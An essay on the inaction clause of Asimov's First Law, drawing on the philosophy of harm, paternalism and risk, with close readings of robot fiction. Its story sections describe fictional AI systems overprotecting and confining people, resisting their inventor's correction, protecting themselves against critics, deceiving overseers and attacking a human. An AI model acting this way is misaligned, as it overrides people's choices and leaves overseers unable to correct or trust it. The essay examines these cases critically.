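# Inaction clauses in robot safety rules: does a duty to prevent harm forbid allowing small harms?

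## What is the inaction clause, and why is it a problem?

The inaction clause is the second half of the First Law of Robotics, the highest-ranking of three rules that the American writer Isaac Asimov (1920–1992) gave to the robots in his science fiction. It forbids a robot to stand by while a person comes to harm. The Three Laws began as a device for generating stories, but their influence spread to real machines: Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot in 1958, credited his fascination with robots to reading Asimov. Asimov (1942), in *Runaround*, a story about two engineers in trouble on Mercury, first set out all three laws together:

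1. A robot "may not injure a human being" (the injury clause) "or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm" (the inaction clause).
2. A robot "must obey the orders given it by human beings", unless obeying would mean breaking the First Law.
3. A robot "must protect its own existence", so long as doing so "does not conflict with the First or Second Laws".

A robot can satisfy the First Law's injury clause by doing nothing, even by being switched off. The inaction clause, however, requires it to act whenever a person is about to come to harm and it could do something about it, whoever caused the danger and whatever else the robot was doing. The philosopher James Moor illustrated where this leads with a robot that roams the world trying to prevent harm. Nick Bostrom pointed out in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that there is always some action that would make an injury to somebody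 very slightly less likely, so if the First Law means keeping that likelihood as low as possible, a robot would never get to the other two laws.

The wording makes the clause broader still. The injury clause uses the verb "injure", which suggests cuts and broken bones, but the inaction clause uses the noun "harm", which can cover much more. In *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), the book that collected the early stories, the robot psychologist Susan Calvin asks a colleague what kind of harm the law means. He answers "Any kind", and she lists hurt feelings, a deflated ego and blasted hopes. His answer fits an absolute reading of the clause, on which the robot breaks the rule whenever it fails to prevent a harm it could have prevented, even a stubbed toe or a snub. The main rival is a minimising reading, on which the robot must choose whichever option leaves the least harm in total.

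Under either reading, a robot still needs a way to recognise harm. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treated the stories as a thought experiment for working computer engineers and singled out "injury" and "harm" as especially hard to define. A robot would have to distinguish between death, mortal danger and lesser injuries, and if it had any awareness of human feelings, it would have to weigh psychological harm as well. Clarke also noticed that in many of the stories a robot cannot act without putting somebody at some risk. A useful robot therefore has to judge how much risk is tolerable, but the First Law doesn't specify a limit.

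Another problem is that the inaction clause, as part of the First Law, overrides the duty to obey, so a person who wants the robot to keep away cannot make it do so. In *Runaround*, one of the engineers deliberately walks into lethal sunlight, hoping the clause will make a malfunctioning robot rescue him. A second robot comes after him as well, and his direct order to stay away has no effect. Asimov explains this through "potentials" in the robot's brain. A strong drive for self-preservation can outweigh a casually given order, but neither orders nor self-preservation can outweigh the First Law. The engineer did want to be rescued, but the robot would have treated someone who sincerely wanted to be left alone the same way.

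### Where the clause came from

Asimov later recalled that when he began writing robot stories in 1940, he was tired of the stock plot in which a robot destroys its creator. In a 1980 essay that Inside Science quotes, he wrote that a robot "should be engineered to meet certain safety standards" like any other machine.

That aim explains the injury clause well enough, and a similar idea appeared in print. "Adam Link's Vengeance" (1940), by the brothers Earl and Otto Binder, includes the thought that a robot "must never kill a human, of his own free will". Asimov had met the brothers in 1939 and admired their first story about the same robot.

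The comparison with ordinary machines gives much less support to the inaction clause. Asimov argued in later life that well-designed tools already follow a version of his laws, with the First Law becoming "A tool must not be unsafe to use". A hammer with a proper handle meets that standard, and nobody expects it to protect its owner from unrelated dangers, such as a fall on the stairs. Some devices do guard against dangers they did not create, but their role is narrow. A smoke alarm, for example, detects a single hazard and can only sound a warning. No ordinary tool has both a general duty to rescue people and the strength to carry it out by force.

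In his autobiography, Asimov traced the inaction clause to "The Latest Decalogue", a satire by the English poet Arthur Hugh Clough (1819–1861) that rewrites the Ten Commandments for people who want to keep them with the least inconvenience. Clough's version of the commandment against killing is "Thou shalt not kill, but needst not strive / officiously to keep alive". He is mocking respectable people who think they have done their duty because they have killed nobody. A robot with only the injury clause could likewise watch a toddler drown in a paddling pool without breaking its rule.

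The second half of Asimov's First Law closes that gap. It also drops "officiously," the one word in Clough's couplet that might have limited the duty to help. The word describes help that is pushy or unwelcome. Clough was being ironic, but such help does exist, and the inaction clause doesn't distinguish it from other ways of keeping people from harm.

It is less clear who first put the laws into words. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*, Asimov credited John W. Campbell, editor of the magazine *Astounding*, with formulating all three in a conversation in December 1940, while Campbell thought they were already implicit in Asimov's stories. Asimov later enthusiastically adopted a friend's suggestion that the two men had produced them together.

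The inaction clause is a little harder to date than the laws themselves. The First Law appeared by itself in "Liar!" in May 1941, ten months before *Runaround*, and the version of "Liar!" that most readers know includes the words about inaction. But *Damned Lies and Robotics* (2021), a blog post comparing the magazine text with the 1950 book, reports that Asimov made a big change to the First Law passage when he revised the story. March 1942 is therefore the safer date for the clause in its familiar form.

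### Harm, choice and competence

People use the word "harm" in two senses, and much of the trouble with the clause comes from confusing them. *Harm in itself* is any setback to a person, such as a needle prick, a bruise or a spoiled afternoon, regardless of what it prevents. *Overall harm* is being worse off, all things considered, than one would otherwise have been. A needle prick that prevents a disease is a harm in itself but not an overall harm.

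In Asimov's first robot story, the robot Robbie harms a girl in one sense but not the other. Clarke points to the moment when Robbie snatches her from the path of a tractor without slowing down, and knocks the breath out of her. This is a harm in itself, but she ends up far better off. Overall harm is the more sensible measure here, but it is harder to apply because it requires predicting what would have happened if the robot hadn't acted. That is easy when a tractor is about to hit a child, but most harms that a household robot might prevent or permit are harder to forecast.

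Philosophers distinguish between *doing* harm, which means bringing it about, and *allowing* harm, which means not preventing it. Someone who pushes a man into a pond does harm, while someone who walks past as he struggles in the water allows it. Many people judge the push more harshly, but philosophers dispute whether they are right to. Asimov's First Law forbids both, and nothing in its wording suggests that one is worse than the other.

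Some of a robot's acts are hard to classify as either doing harm or allowing it. If a robot is steadying a child's bicycle and lets go, that looks like doing harm because the robot moves its hand, but it also looks like allowing harm because the robot merely stops preventing a fall.

An *intervention* is anything a robot does to prevent a harm that it did not start, from a spoken warning to physical restraint. *Paternalism* is interfering with a person's choice, against their will, for their own good. Taking a drunk driver's car keys to protect other people on the road is interference but not paternalism, because it is not done for the driver's own good. Catching a climber who asked for a spotter is not paternalism either, because it does not go against the climber's will. A warning that leaves the person free to carry on is hardly paternalism, because it barely interferes with their choice.

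Paternalism towards small children is ordinary parenting. It becomes contentious with a *competent adult*, meaning an adult able to understand a decision, weigh it and accept its consequences. Competence in this sense does not require prudence, so a competent adult can fully understand a risk and still make a choice that others think foolish.

### Four cases in one house

Suppose a robot works in the home of a couple, their six-year-old daughter and four-year-old son, and a seventy-six-year-old grandfather. The robot is strong, quick and attentive, and it must obey the First Law.

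In the vaccination case, the girl is due for an injection that the robot can give. The needle will hurt for a moment, but the vaccine will protect her from a disease that could put her in hospital. The same child bears the pain and gets the protection. On the absolute reading, the robot has no permitted option, because giving the injection breaks the injury clause and withholding it breaks the inaction clause by leaving her open to the disease. Calling a nurse does not help, since the robot would then be allowing a needle prick it could have stopped. Whether the robot may give the injection depends on which sense of harm the law uses, and on whether a robot may itself inflict the lesser kind.

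**The graze.** The girl likes to run too fast down a gravel path, and the robot can catch her every time. If it lets her fall once, she will graze a knee and may learn how gravel behaves underfoot, which could save her from a broken wrist on a steeper path later. Again one child bears the small harm and avoids the large one, but here the robot only allows the harm rather than inflicting it. The benefit is also less certain. A vaccine works whether or not the child pays attention, but the graze helps only if the girl learns from it, and she might learn nothing or become afraid of running. Even if we agree on what "harm" means, we need evidence about how children learn to settle this case.

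**The drawer and the pan.** The boy is about to shut his finger in a kitchen drawer. Across the room, a pan of hot oil is sliding towards his sister and his grandfather. The robot can reach the boy or the pan in time, but not both, and it goes to the pan. It allows a small harm to the boy, a bruised finger, to spare the other two. He is worse off overall than if the robot had come to him, so a benefit to him can't justify the harm, as it could with the needle. Any justification has to compare one person's harm with other people's.

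The First Law has no instructions for making that comparison, and Asimov's robots make it differently. In one passage that Clarke collects, a robot may not harm a human being of any sort, good or bad, which suggests that everyone counts equally. In another, a robot tells someone that it has to put that person's safety ahead of anyone else's. A robot like that might go to the drawer if it belonged to the boy.

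On a frosty morning, the grandfather wants to take the cliff path, as he has on most mornings for forty years. He is a competent adult who knows about the ice and his bad hip, and he has heard his doctor's opinion. The robot could stop him by bolting the door. If it lets him go and he slips, the fall may not prevent any larger harm, since it would teach him nothing he needs to learn and make nobody else safer. The walk is worth a great deal to him, but a robot that counts only harms would give that no weight.

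Being locked in is arguably a harm too, which would make the walk like the other cases, with a small harm on one side and a possible large one on the other. But somebody would have to decide how bad it is to be overruled in one's own home, and a robot that judged this harm to be minor would still bolt the door. The grandfather would probably say that the decision belongs to him. That is a claim about authority, so counting injuries can't confirm or refute it.

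Because of these differences, a single amendment to the clause is unlikely to deal with all four cases. Suppose a designer rewrote the clause to cover only overall harm. The needle would no longer count as a breach, and the graze might not, if the forecast about learning is correct, but the boy's finger would still count as one. If the designer instead told the robot to keep everyone's total harm as low as possible, the robot would go to the pan, but it would also have a reason to keep the grandfather indoors every winter. Deleting the clause, as the engineers do in a 1947 Asimov story, would let the grandfather go for his walk, but it would also let the robot ignore the oil.

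In real households, these cases will also overlap. A twelve-year-old who wants to climb a tall tree in the garden has chosen a risk, like the grandfather, and may learn from a fall, like the girl on the gravel. But she is not yet a competent adult, and the fall could be a bad one.

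## What do the stories show about keeping or deleting the clause?

A story can test a rule the way a counterexample tests a mathematical claim. If robots in a story follow a rule exactly and something terrible happens, the rule allows it, even though the robots are imaginary. We can't learn from a story how often this would happen or how bad it would be, because the author decides both. The trouble may also come from something else the author added rather than from the rule.

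### Robots in the radiation

Asimov's "Little Lost Robot" (March 1947) takes place at Hyper Base, a research station on an asteroid. Physicists there sometimes have to stand briefly in a moderate field of gamma rays. This has no physiological effect on them, but the nearest robot comes running. If the field is very weak, the robot reaches the man and drags him out, and work stops until the staff have cleared all the robots from the area. If the field is slightly stronger, the radiation destroys the robot's brain before it reaches him, and the base loses an expensive machine.

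The staff tell the robots that the exposure is safe, but this fails even though the robots don't dispute the physics. A man can stay in the field for half an hour without harm, but the robots object that he might forget the time and stay for an hour, and no fact about gamma rays can rule that out. A human safety officer would call the risk tolerable, but the First Law sets no such threshold. The staff then argue that the robots are risking their own lives on a remote chance, and order them to stay out as harshly as they can. Neither works, because self-preservation is the Third Law and obedience is the Second, and both yield to the First.

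Knowing for certain that a person was safe might not have stopped the robots from intervening. In a test later in the story, the robot psychologist Susan Calvin seats a man under a falling weight, which a force beam knocks aside at the last moment. She repeats the drop until the robots have seen it ten times, and they leap forward to save him every time, although the mathematician Peter Bogert thinks they must have realised by the third or fourth drop that he was safe. Bogert calls the leap a "forced reaction". In these robots the clause works partly as a reflex, so explaining that someone is safe can't switch it off.

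The robots can accept that a rescue is impossible, even though they can't accept that one is unnecessary. For the next test, Calvin tells them that electric cables lie between them and the man, and that touching the cables would kill them. She expects the ordinary robots to try to reach him anyway, but none of them moves. One explains that it would have died on the way, that the weight would still have crushed the man, and that someone else might later have come to harm without a robot there to help.

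This suggests a remedy that nobody at Hyper Base mentions trying. The base was losing robots in the stronger fields, where they could never have reached the men, and somebody could have told them so. Bogert does something similar before the last test, and the robots are relieved to hear that they may stay in their seats. In the weak fields, where a rescue would succeed, a timer and a loudspeaker might have dealt with the robots' fear that a man would lose track of time. But a robot that can't take chances would probably worry that the loudspeaker could break.

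The authorities delete the clause instead. On a secret government order, the manufacturer builds a dozen robots whose First Law reads only "No robot may harm a human being". These robots do not interfere with the physicists.

### The falling weight

One of the modified robots, Nestor 10, disappears after an irritable physicist tells it to "go lose yourself". It obeys by hiding among sixty-two robots that look identical but have the whole First Law. Calvin wants to destroy all sixty-three. Bogert thinks this is absurd, since even the modified robots can't harm anyone, and he challenges her to describe one way in which they could. Her answer has three steps:

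1. The robot drops a heavy weight over a man. It knows that it is strong and fast enough to snatch the weight away before it lands, so it isn't harming him, and the injury clause allows the drop.
2. The weight is now falling, and the robot is "no longer the active medium". Gravity is.
3. The robot changes its mind and doesn't catch the weight. That is mere inaction, which the modified law doesn't mention.

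The man is crushed, and the robot has broken no rule. Clarke concluded that deleting the inaction clause undermines the rest of the First Law. He is right about the law as worded in the story, but a smaller change than restoring the clause would stop this robot.

The trick depends on splitting one killing into two steps and judging each separately. We don't judge people this way. If a workman opens a manhole and wanders off, and a pedestrian falls in, he can't defend himself by saying that opening it hurt nobody and leaving was only inaction. He had a duty to deal with the danger because he created it. A designer could add the same principle to the injury clause by requiring a robot to prevent any danger it has created from injuring someone. That robot would have to catch the weight, but it could ignore a physicist standing in gamma rays it didn't cause. Calvin's example therefore shows that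 the injury clause was too narrow, not that a robot needs a general duty to prevent harm.

The repair has its own problems, because someone has to decide which dangers a robot created. Nestor 10 used to help the physicist with the field generators. If a robot helps to switch on a gamma field, it has arguably created the danger to the man inside, and it may have to drag him out. A designer could instead forbid the drop as too risky, but then the rule would need a limit on acceptable risk.

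Neither version would make a robot catch a weight that somebody else had dropped. Many people would think the robot should catch it, but they would need a different argument from Calvin's.

Calvin also has a psychological argument. She believes that robots are superior to people and resent taking orders from them, and that only the First Law keeps them submissive. The final test gives her some support. Bogert warns the robots about gamma rays, but the rays between them and Calvin are harmless infrared. Only Nestor 10 has learned enough physics to tell the difference, so only Nestor 10 gets up to save her. When she identifies it, it attacks her.

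But Nestor 10 attacks Calvin directly, which the injury clause still forbids, and she thinks that what was left of the law was holding it back. No robot in the story tries her loophole with the weight. Bogert's calculations show that the modified robots have less stable brains than ordinary ones. Asimov therefore changed both the rule and the stability of the robots' brains, so a reader can't tell how much of the violence to blame on the missing clause.

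The physicist stops the attack by flooding the room with gamma rays for five seconds, long enough to disable the robot but not to hurt Calvin. Calvin had just told the staff to get the ordinary robots out of the room. If they had still been there, the inaction clause would have made them oppose the exposure that saved her.

### Protection without a limit

Four months later, the same magazine printed Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), a story about robots that keep the duty to protect people and have the power to carry it out everywhere. These humanoids are small black machines, all run by one great brain on a distant planet, and their single Prime Directive is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". In *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, an appreciation for the Libertarian Futurist Society, Stoddard argues that Williamson was looking at Asimov's benevolent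 robots from a different angle. *Astounding Science Fiction* (1947) printed a warning under the story's title that to serve mankind was good but to protect it was to destroy it.

The humanoids arrive in Two Rivers, where a man named Underhill sells older, clumsier robots. When he drives through a red light, a humanoid tells him that driving is too dangerous for humans and that every car will eventually have a humanoid driver. Soon Underhill can't open his own windows, in case someone falls out, or run his own bath, in case someone drowns. The humanoids take away his wife's kitchen knives, sewing needles and novels about unhappy people. They also take her sweets, because being even slightly overweight shortens life. Their son has to give up his football, skates and pocketknife. When Underhill asks bitterly whether the children may at least have wooden blocks, a humanoid tells him that wood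 is dangerously hard and can splinter, and offers plastic ones.

If the directive is read as absolute, every one of these bans is correct. Children do get splinters from wooden blocks. A robot that must prevent every preventable harm will stop only when it runs out of time or strength, and the humanoids have plenty of both. Underhill's own robots can barely serve soup without spilling it, so nobody would have noticed if they had the same directive. The directive therefore requires much more of a capable robot than of a feeble one, and a rule that seems harmless in an early model may not be harmless in a later one.

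A robot that counts unhappiness as a harm may still overprotect people, because it can treat their unhappiness and leave the restrictions in place. Williamson's humanoids do this with drugs, hypnosis and brain surgery. By the end, Underhill is frantically assuring one of them that he is perfectly happy and that it won't have to operate. The story answers a possible defence of the clause, that a robot counting every harm would eventually back off because overprotection makes people miserable. Adding "loss of freedom" to the list of harms wouldn't be enough to protect freedom either, if the robot may change people so that they no longer mind losing it.

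The humanoids' inventor, an old man called Sledge, sees what the directive lacks and tries to amend it so that people will be free "to risk their lives if they pleased". The humanoids stop him because he designed their central brain to protect the directive from human meddling. Williamson, like Asimov, thus gives the trouble a second cause. The government in "Little Lost Robot" can order robots built with a different law, but Sledge can't change his humanoids' directive. Almost any mistaken rule would be frightening if nobody could correct it, so the horror comes partly from the duty to protect and partly from Sledge's inability to change it.

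Sledge also has a personal exemption, under which the humanoids may neither help nor hinder him unless he asks. The exemption ranks below the directive, so they override it when he tries to change the directive, overpowering him and putting him on a ship, and again when he builds a weapon to destroy them. When he then collapses, a humanoid stands by without helping, because the danger to the directive has passed and the exemption applies again. He gets medical care only by giving up the exemption entirely. A useful opt-out would have to outrank the duty to protect and let a person refuse one kind of help without refusing all of it.

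Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, an essay comparing the two authors, finds the same basic assumptions in Asimov's laws and Williamson's directive, although Asimov saw a way to improve human life and Williamson saw a threat to freedom. According to Kirkus Reviews, Williamson's later novel about the same robots, *The Humanoids*, is more hopeful than *With Folded Hands*. The earlier story shows that a duty to prevent harm can justify confining people for their own safety, but not how likely a robot with that duty would be to do so.

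### Harming some people for humanity's sake

The humanoids say that they cannot injure anyone "unless to prevent greater injury to another". In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), Asimov explored the possible consequences of such an exception. Four giant computers, the Machines, run the world's economy under the First Law. They have begun to make small mistakes, with too much steel produced, a canal in Mexico two months late, and a mercury mine in Spain in trouble. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, asks Calvin what has gone wrong.

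Calvin thinks nothing has. The people harmed by these mistakes are linked to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. She reasons that because the Machines serve all of humanity, the First Law's "human being" becomes "humanity" for them. Economic disruption would harm humanity most, and its most likely cause is the destruction of the Machines. The Machines must therefore protect themselves first, which they do by quietly moving their opponents into harmless jobs.

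In the original laws, self-preservation came last. The Machines have derived it from the duty to prevent harm, which gives it the highest priority. Troynovant points out that the humanoids reason the same way, since they could not serve or guard anyone if they ceased to exist. In both stories, a strong enough duty to protect people gives a robot a reason to treat its critics as a danger and a reason to deceive. The humanoids lie about what they did to Sledge's brain. When Byerley asks a Machine about the steel, it replies only that "The matter admits of no explanation", and Calvin suspects that the truth would make people unhappy.

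According to Calvin, the Machines cannot harm anyone "more than minimally, and that only to save a greater number". The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls this a technical violation of the First Law that involves only very small harm. One victim loses his factory and takes a humbler job at a rival plant, which seems fairly small. But the canal's chief engineer loses his post after a cave-in, which he blames on figures from the Machine. A local official recalls that nobody died. If Calvin is right, the Machine arranged the accident, and cave-ins can kill. This Machine apparently accepted the risk of burying a construction crew, although the robots at Hyper Base wouldn't accept even the risk of a man forgetting the time. Asimov doesn't explain whether "minimally" refers to the harm that occurs or to the harm that might have occurred.

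Byerley responds to Calvin's theory with "How horrible!" and she replies, "Perhaps how wonderful!" They are talking about the same events, and readers can't tell from the story which of them is right.

Asimov later turned Calvin's reworded law into a formal one in the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985). The Zeroth Law, so called because it outranks the First, forbids a robot to injure humanity or, by failing to act, let it be harmed. This inaction clause means a robot must watch for dangers to the whole species. The law omits Calvin's limit, so nothing in its wording restricts how badly a robot may treat one person for the sake of everyone.

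Clarke quotes a good objection from a roboticist in the novel, who argues that anyone can see an injury to a particular person but asks, "Can you point to humanity?" A robot later replies that it can imagine sensing the hum of all human minds together, but this is little help to a robot that isn't telepathic. Another of Asimov's robots complains that the First Law deals with individuals and certainties, while the new law deals with vague groups and probabilities. Clarke responds that harm to individuals is also a matter of probability, though it is far easier to estimate.

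At the end of the novel, the robot Giskard could stop a plot that will slowly make the Earth radioactive. It lets the plot go ahead because it believes that humanity will do better if people have to leave and settle other worlds. The First Law would have forbidden this harm through inaction, but the Zeroth Law overrides the First. Giskard can't be sure that it judged correctly, and the doubt destroys its brain.

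Clarke thought the Zeroth Law would make robots more paternalistic, partly because Asimov's robots adopt it after deciding they are better judges than anyone else. The main human character in the robot novels had already offered a cynical version of the First Law, in which a robot must not hurt a person unless it can find a way to prove that the hurt is for that person's ultimate good.

### Deleting the clause again

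Roger MacBride Allen returned to the idea of deleting the clause in *Isaac Asimov's Caliban* (1993), the first of his authorised sequels. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, these books include "New Law" robots, which lack the inaction clause as Nestor 10 did, and traditional robots that still have it. They also include an experimental robot, Caliban, which has no laws and develops its own ethics.

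Hyper Base deleted the clause to stop robots from interrupting experiments. Allen's robot designer has a reason closer to Williamson's: people have become idle and dependent because they let Three-Law robots do so much for them. Some later rules for real robots also omit the clause.

Comparing the novels with "Little Lost Robot" reveals little about how dangerous it is to delete the clause. In that story, the twelve modified robots worked for nine months without hurting anyone before one of them attacked Calvin, but Asimov could as easily have written that none of them did, or that all twelve did.

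## Does the clause forbid a small harm that prevents a larger one?

A designer who keeps the inaction clause has to decide how strictly a robot should follow it. Under the absolute reading, every preventable harm breaks the rule, and sometimes a robot would break it whatever it did.

### When every option breaks the rule

The vaccination is one such case, since the robot breaks the injury clause by giving the injection and the inaction clause by withholding it. The First Law does not rank either clause above the other.

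The inaction clause conflicts with itself in the case of the graze. Suppose a fall on the gravel today would save the girl from a broken wrist next year. If the robot doesn't catch her, it allows the graze, but if it does, she misses the lesson and the robot fails to prevent the fracture. The robot itself doesn't injure her in either case, so the injury clause doesn't apply.

A clever robot could sometimes prevent both the small harm and the larger one. It might replace the needle with a nasal spray, or never leave the girl's side, so that it could catch her today and again next year. But she would then have a bodyguard for life, which is roughly what Williamson's humanoids provide. In other cases the robot can't avoid the small harm, since nobody can remove an appendix without cutting the patient.

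The absolute reading also gives the robot no help in choosing between two breaches. Clarke quotes a later Asimov passage about a robot that, when it judges two options to be exactly equal in the misery they produce, picks one unpredictably and sticks to it. That is sensible if the harms are equal, but on the absolute reading a needle prick and a week in hospital are both simply breaches, so the robot has no better basis than chance for deciding whether to vaccinate.

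The robot has to consider how bad each harm is, because counting breaches won't always identify the worse one. The sliding pan of oil threatens two people and the kitchen drawer threatens one, so a robot that counted would correctly go to the pan. But if the grandfather had left the room, the count would be tied at one each, even though the oil would scald the girl and the drawer would only bruise her brother's finger.

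Some of Asimov's characters reach this conclusion. One says that "The First Law is not absolute" and asks what should happen if harming one person would save two others, or three billion. Clarke found such passages hard to reconcile with each other and with the strict wording of the law, which doesn't mention total harm. Reading the law as a duty to minimise total harm is therefore closer to amending it than to interpreting it.

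### Adding up the harm

On the minimising reading, the robot gives every possible harm a score for its severity. For each option, it multiplies each score by the probability of that harm and adds up the results for everyone affected:

*total harm of an option = sum of (probability × severity) over all the possible harms*

It then takes the option with the lowest total. The total gives equal weight to harms the robot would cause and harms it would only allow. The vaccination is then an easy choice, because a moment's pain scores so low that even a small chance of a serious disease outweighs it.

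The formula gives less definite answers when the benefit comes later. Suppose the girl wants to climb a low apple tree. She might graze a knee, but the practice will make her less likely to have a serious fall when she is older. In the invented figures below, a graze scores 1 and a serious fall scores 100.

| Expected harm | Robot stops the climb | Robot allows the climb |
|---|---|---|
| Graze today | 0 | 10% × 1 = 0.1 |
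| Serious fall in later years | 3% × 100 = 3 | 2% × 100 = 2 |
| Total | 3 | 2.1 |

A robot that looks only one step ahead uses only the first row. It compares 0.1 with 0 and stops the climb. The comparison is the same every day, so the robot will stop every climb. Each decision minimizes that day's harm, but the girl will reach the age of ten without ever having climbed a tree.

A robot that counts the later years compares 3 with 2.1 and lets her climb. Both robots minimise harm, so the instruction also needs to specify how far ahead to look.

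The permission is also fragile, and any one of these changes would reverse it:

- The designer scores a serious fall at less than ten times a graze.
- The robot puts the chance that she will learn anything from the climb at less than one in ten.
- The tree is taller, so that the climb itself carries a 1 per cent chance of a serious fall. This adds 1 to the right-hand column and brings it to 3.1.

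The robot will usually know much more about the first row than about the second. It can see the branch and the child, but it can do little better than guess how one climb will affect her falls years later, and evidence about how children learn can only narrow the range. A robot told to ignore poorly supported forecasts will behave much like the one-step robot. The engineer who gives that instruction may consider it cautious, even though it leaves the girl in more danger overall.

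### Injuring one person to spare others

In the climb, the child who runs the small risk is also the one protected. The formula doesn't require the risk and the protection to go to the same person, because a total doesn't show who suffers.

Suppose the pan of oil is about to spill onto the girl and her grandfather, and a neighbour is standing nearby. The robot can't reach the pan, but it can shove the neighbour into the way, so that one person is burned instead of two. The minimising reading requires the robot to do this, but the neighbour could reasonably object to being used as a shield.

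Asimov's robots sometimes reason this way. In another passage that Clarke collects, a character explains that judging people by talent or usefulness would take so long that the robot could do nothing, and concludes, "So we go by numbers."

The best argument for minimizing the number of people harmed comes from situations in which nobody knows who will be hurt. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, an essay about a paper by the philosopher Kowalczyk, describes three people in suitcases, two in the path of a runaway trolley and one on a bridge above it. Pushing the suitcase off the bridge would kill the person inside and save the other two. Nobody knows who is in which suitcase, so the push would cut each person's risk of death from two thirds to one third, and all their families would want it.

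A family choosing a robot could make a similar argument. If each of them is equally likely to be the person under the pan or the person standing nearby, a robot that minimises total harm makes them all safer. The argument is weaker once the robot is in the kitchen, because it can see who is standing where. The shove would almost certainly burn a neighbour who was completely safe, without benefiting them. The neighbour also had no say in which robot the family bought.

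A designer could instead have the robot total each person's harms separately, so that it could inflict a lesser harm on someone only to spare that same person a greater one. This would permit the injection and rule out the shove. Engineers have tried something similar in a real robot, whose program ranks a collision with a person as less bad than that person's fall into a hole. But separate totals don't settle whether the robot should go to the drawer or the pan, since either way someone gets hurt for lack of help. To choose whom to help, the robot still needs some way to compare harms to different people.

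### Harms, benefits and freedom

The formula gives no weight to any good except the absence of harm. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the grandfather has a 1 per cent chance of breaking his hip on his walk along the icy cliff path, and that a broken hip scores 500. The expected harm is 5 if he walks and 0 if he stays at home, so the robot bolts the door to keep him in.

The designer could treat lost freedom as a harm and give it a score of 10. The robot then lets him go. But if the path is icier next week and his chance of a fall rises to 3 per cent, the expected harm of the walk is 15, and the robot bolts the door again. He can leave his own house only when the weather is safe enough by a standard that a stranger set.

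The obvious remedy is to count benefits too, so that the robot considers only whether each person ends up better or worse off, not the total of harms. Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher of law, gave a reason to be careful with this. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on her argument, *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’*, begin with a puzzle about compensation. Someone has a painful, incurable condition and could not have been born without it. Whether anyone has harmed this person is unclear and depends on how harm and benefit are related.

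Shiffrin argued that preventing a harm can justify acts that providing a benefit can't. Suppose a rescuer can pull an unconscious accident victim to safety only by breaking his arm. The rescuer may do it, even though the victim can't consent. But a doctor may not break an unconscious patient's arm without consent in a procedure that would give the patient a superb memory, even if the patient would be better off overall. Shiffrin called a good like the superb memory a *pure benefit*, one that does not consist in removing or preventing a harm.

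In Shiffrin's best-known example, a rich man wants to share his wealth with the people of a neighbouring island. He can't land there or communicate with them, so he drops gold bars worth millions each from a plane. He tries not to hit anyone, but one bar breaks a man's arm. The injured man keeps the gold and may even be glad of it on balance. Shiffrin thought the rich man had still wronged him and owed him something for the arm.

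Lack of consent can't be the whole explanation, because the accident victim didn't consent either. The difference seems to be whether the arm was broken to prevent harm or to provide a benefit. These purposes aren't always easy to separate. Swimming lessons prevent drowning and are also fun, and a vaccine could count as preventing a disease or as providing immunity.

Shiffrin's distinction counts against a popular proposal to rewrite the First Law so that it forbids only overall harm. Under that version, a robot could break people's arms without asking, provided it paid them enough. The minimising reading avoids this, because payment doesn't reduce the total harm anyone suffers. It still permits the injection because, as Shiffrin would say, the needle prevents something worse.

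But the minimising reading also ignores the pleasure of the grandfather's walk, and Shiffrin's argument doesn't support that. Her argument is about harm that one person inflicts on another without consent. Nobody is inflicting harm on the grandfather, and he chose the risk himself. A designer can consistently hold that a robot must not hurt him to give him a pure benefit, but that he may risk hurting himself to get one.

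Her distinction also affects how a robot's designer might defend letting the girl fall. The designer could say that the fall will save her from a broken wrist, which is a harm prevented, or that it will make her a bolder climber, which is a pure benefit. If the robot tripped her on purpose, only the first reason would do much to justify it. Since the robot merely fails to catch her, the second may help justify it too.

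### Comparing a graze with a death

Even a robot that counts only harms needs a single scale for all of them, one that sets how many grazes are as bad as a fracture and how many humiliations are as bad as a graze. Such a scale may be possible, since health economists routinely put numbers on injuries and illnesses. But they mostly use those numbers to compare treatments across large groups of patients, where an error in one person's case matters less.

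On any such scale, enough small harms will outweigh a large one. If a death is as bad as a million grazes, a robot that can prevent either one death or a million and one grazes must prevent the grazes. A single household robot will never face that choice, but a company that updates the software in millions of robots might face a similar one.

The designer could block this by ranking harms by kind, so that no number of grazes outweighs a death. Philosophers call such a ranking *lexical priority*, because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letters matter only if the first letters match. Clarke asked how a robot should weigh a high chance of a lesser harm to one person against a low chance of a serious harm to another. A lexical ranking doesn't answer his question until the designer decides how to treat a small chance of death.

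### Strict rules in an uncertain world

In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith turned this difficulty into an objection to moral theories that forbid a kind of act, such as killing an innocent person, whatever the consequences. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. The rule against killing the innocent protects him if he has no idea what he is about to do, but not if he is trying to kill the ten. The person with the gun can't be sure which is true.

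Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extended the objection to every theory that gives one consideration absolute priority over another. He set out three ways to apply such a rule when it is uncertain whether an act would break it. All three have bad consequences for a robot under the First Law:

1. **Any risk is too much.** Almost everything carries some risk, so the rule forbids almost everything. A cup of tea might scald the grandfather, and going without it might leave him dehydrated.
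2. **Only certainty counts.** The rule then almost never applies. The robot could watch a toddler crawl towards a pond, since somebody else might come along in time.
3. **Only risks above a threshold count.** The robot has to prevent a serious injury if its probability is above, say, 1 per cent. Below that level, it may weigh the danger against other things.

The first option is worse for a robot than for a person. Lee-Stronach calls it the "Paralysis Problem" in *Morality, Uncertainty*. A person who follows only prohibitions might hope to avoid breaking them by sitting still. A robot bound by the inaction clause can't rely on this, because sitting still also risks letting somebody come to harm.

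Most people would choose a threshold, but any exact figure will look arbitrary. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, gives the example of a man who has tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. It would be odd if he were allowed to go when the probability that he had promised was 27 per cent but strictly forbidden to go at 28 per cent. Engineers may find this less troubling than philosophers do, since they routinely set arbitrary limits, such as a speed limit of 30, which is useful even though 31 is hardly more dangerous.

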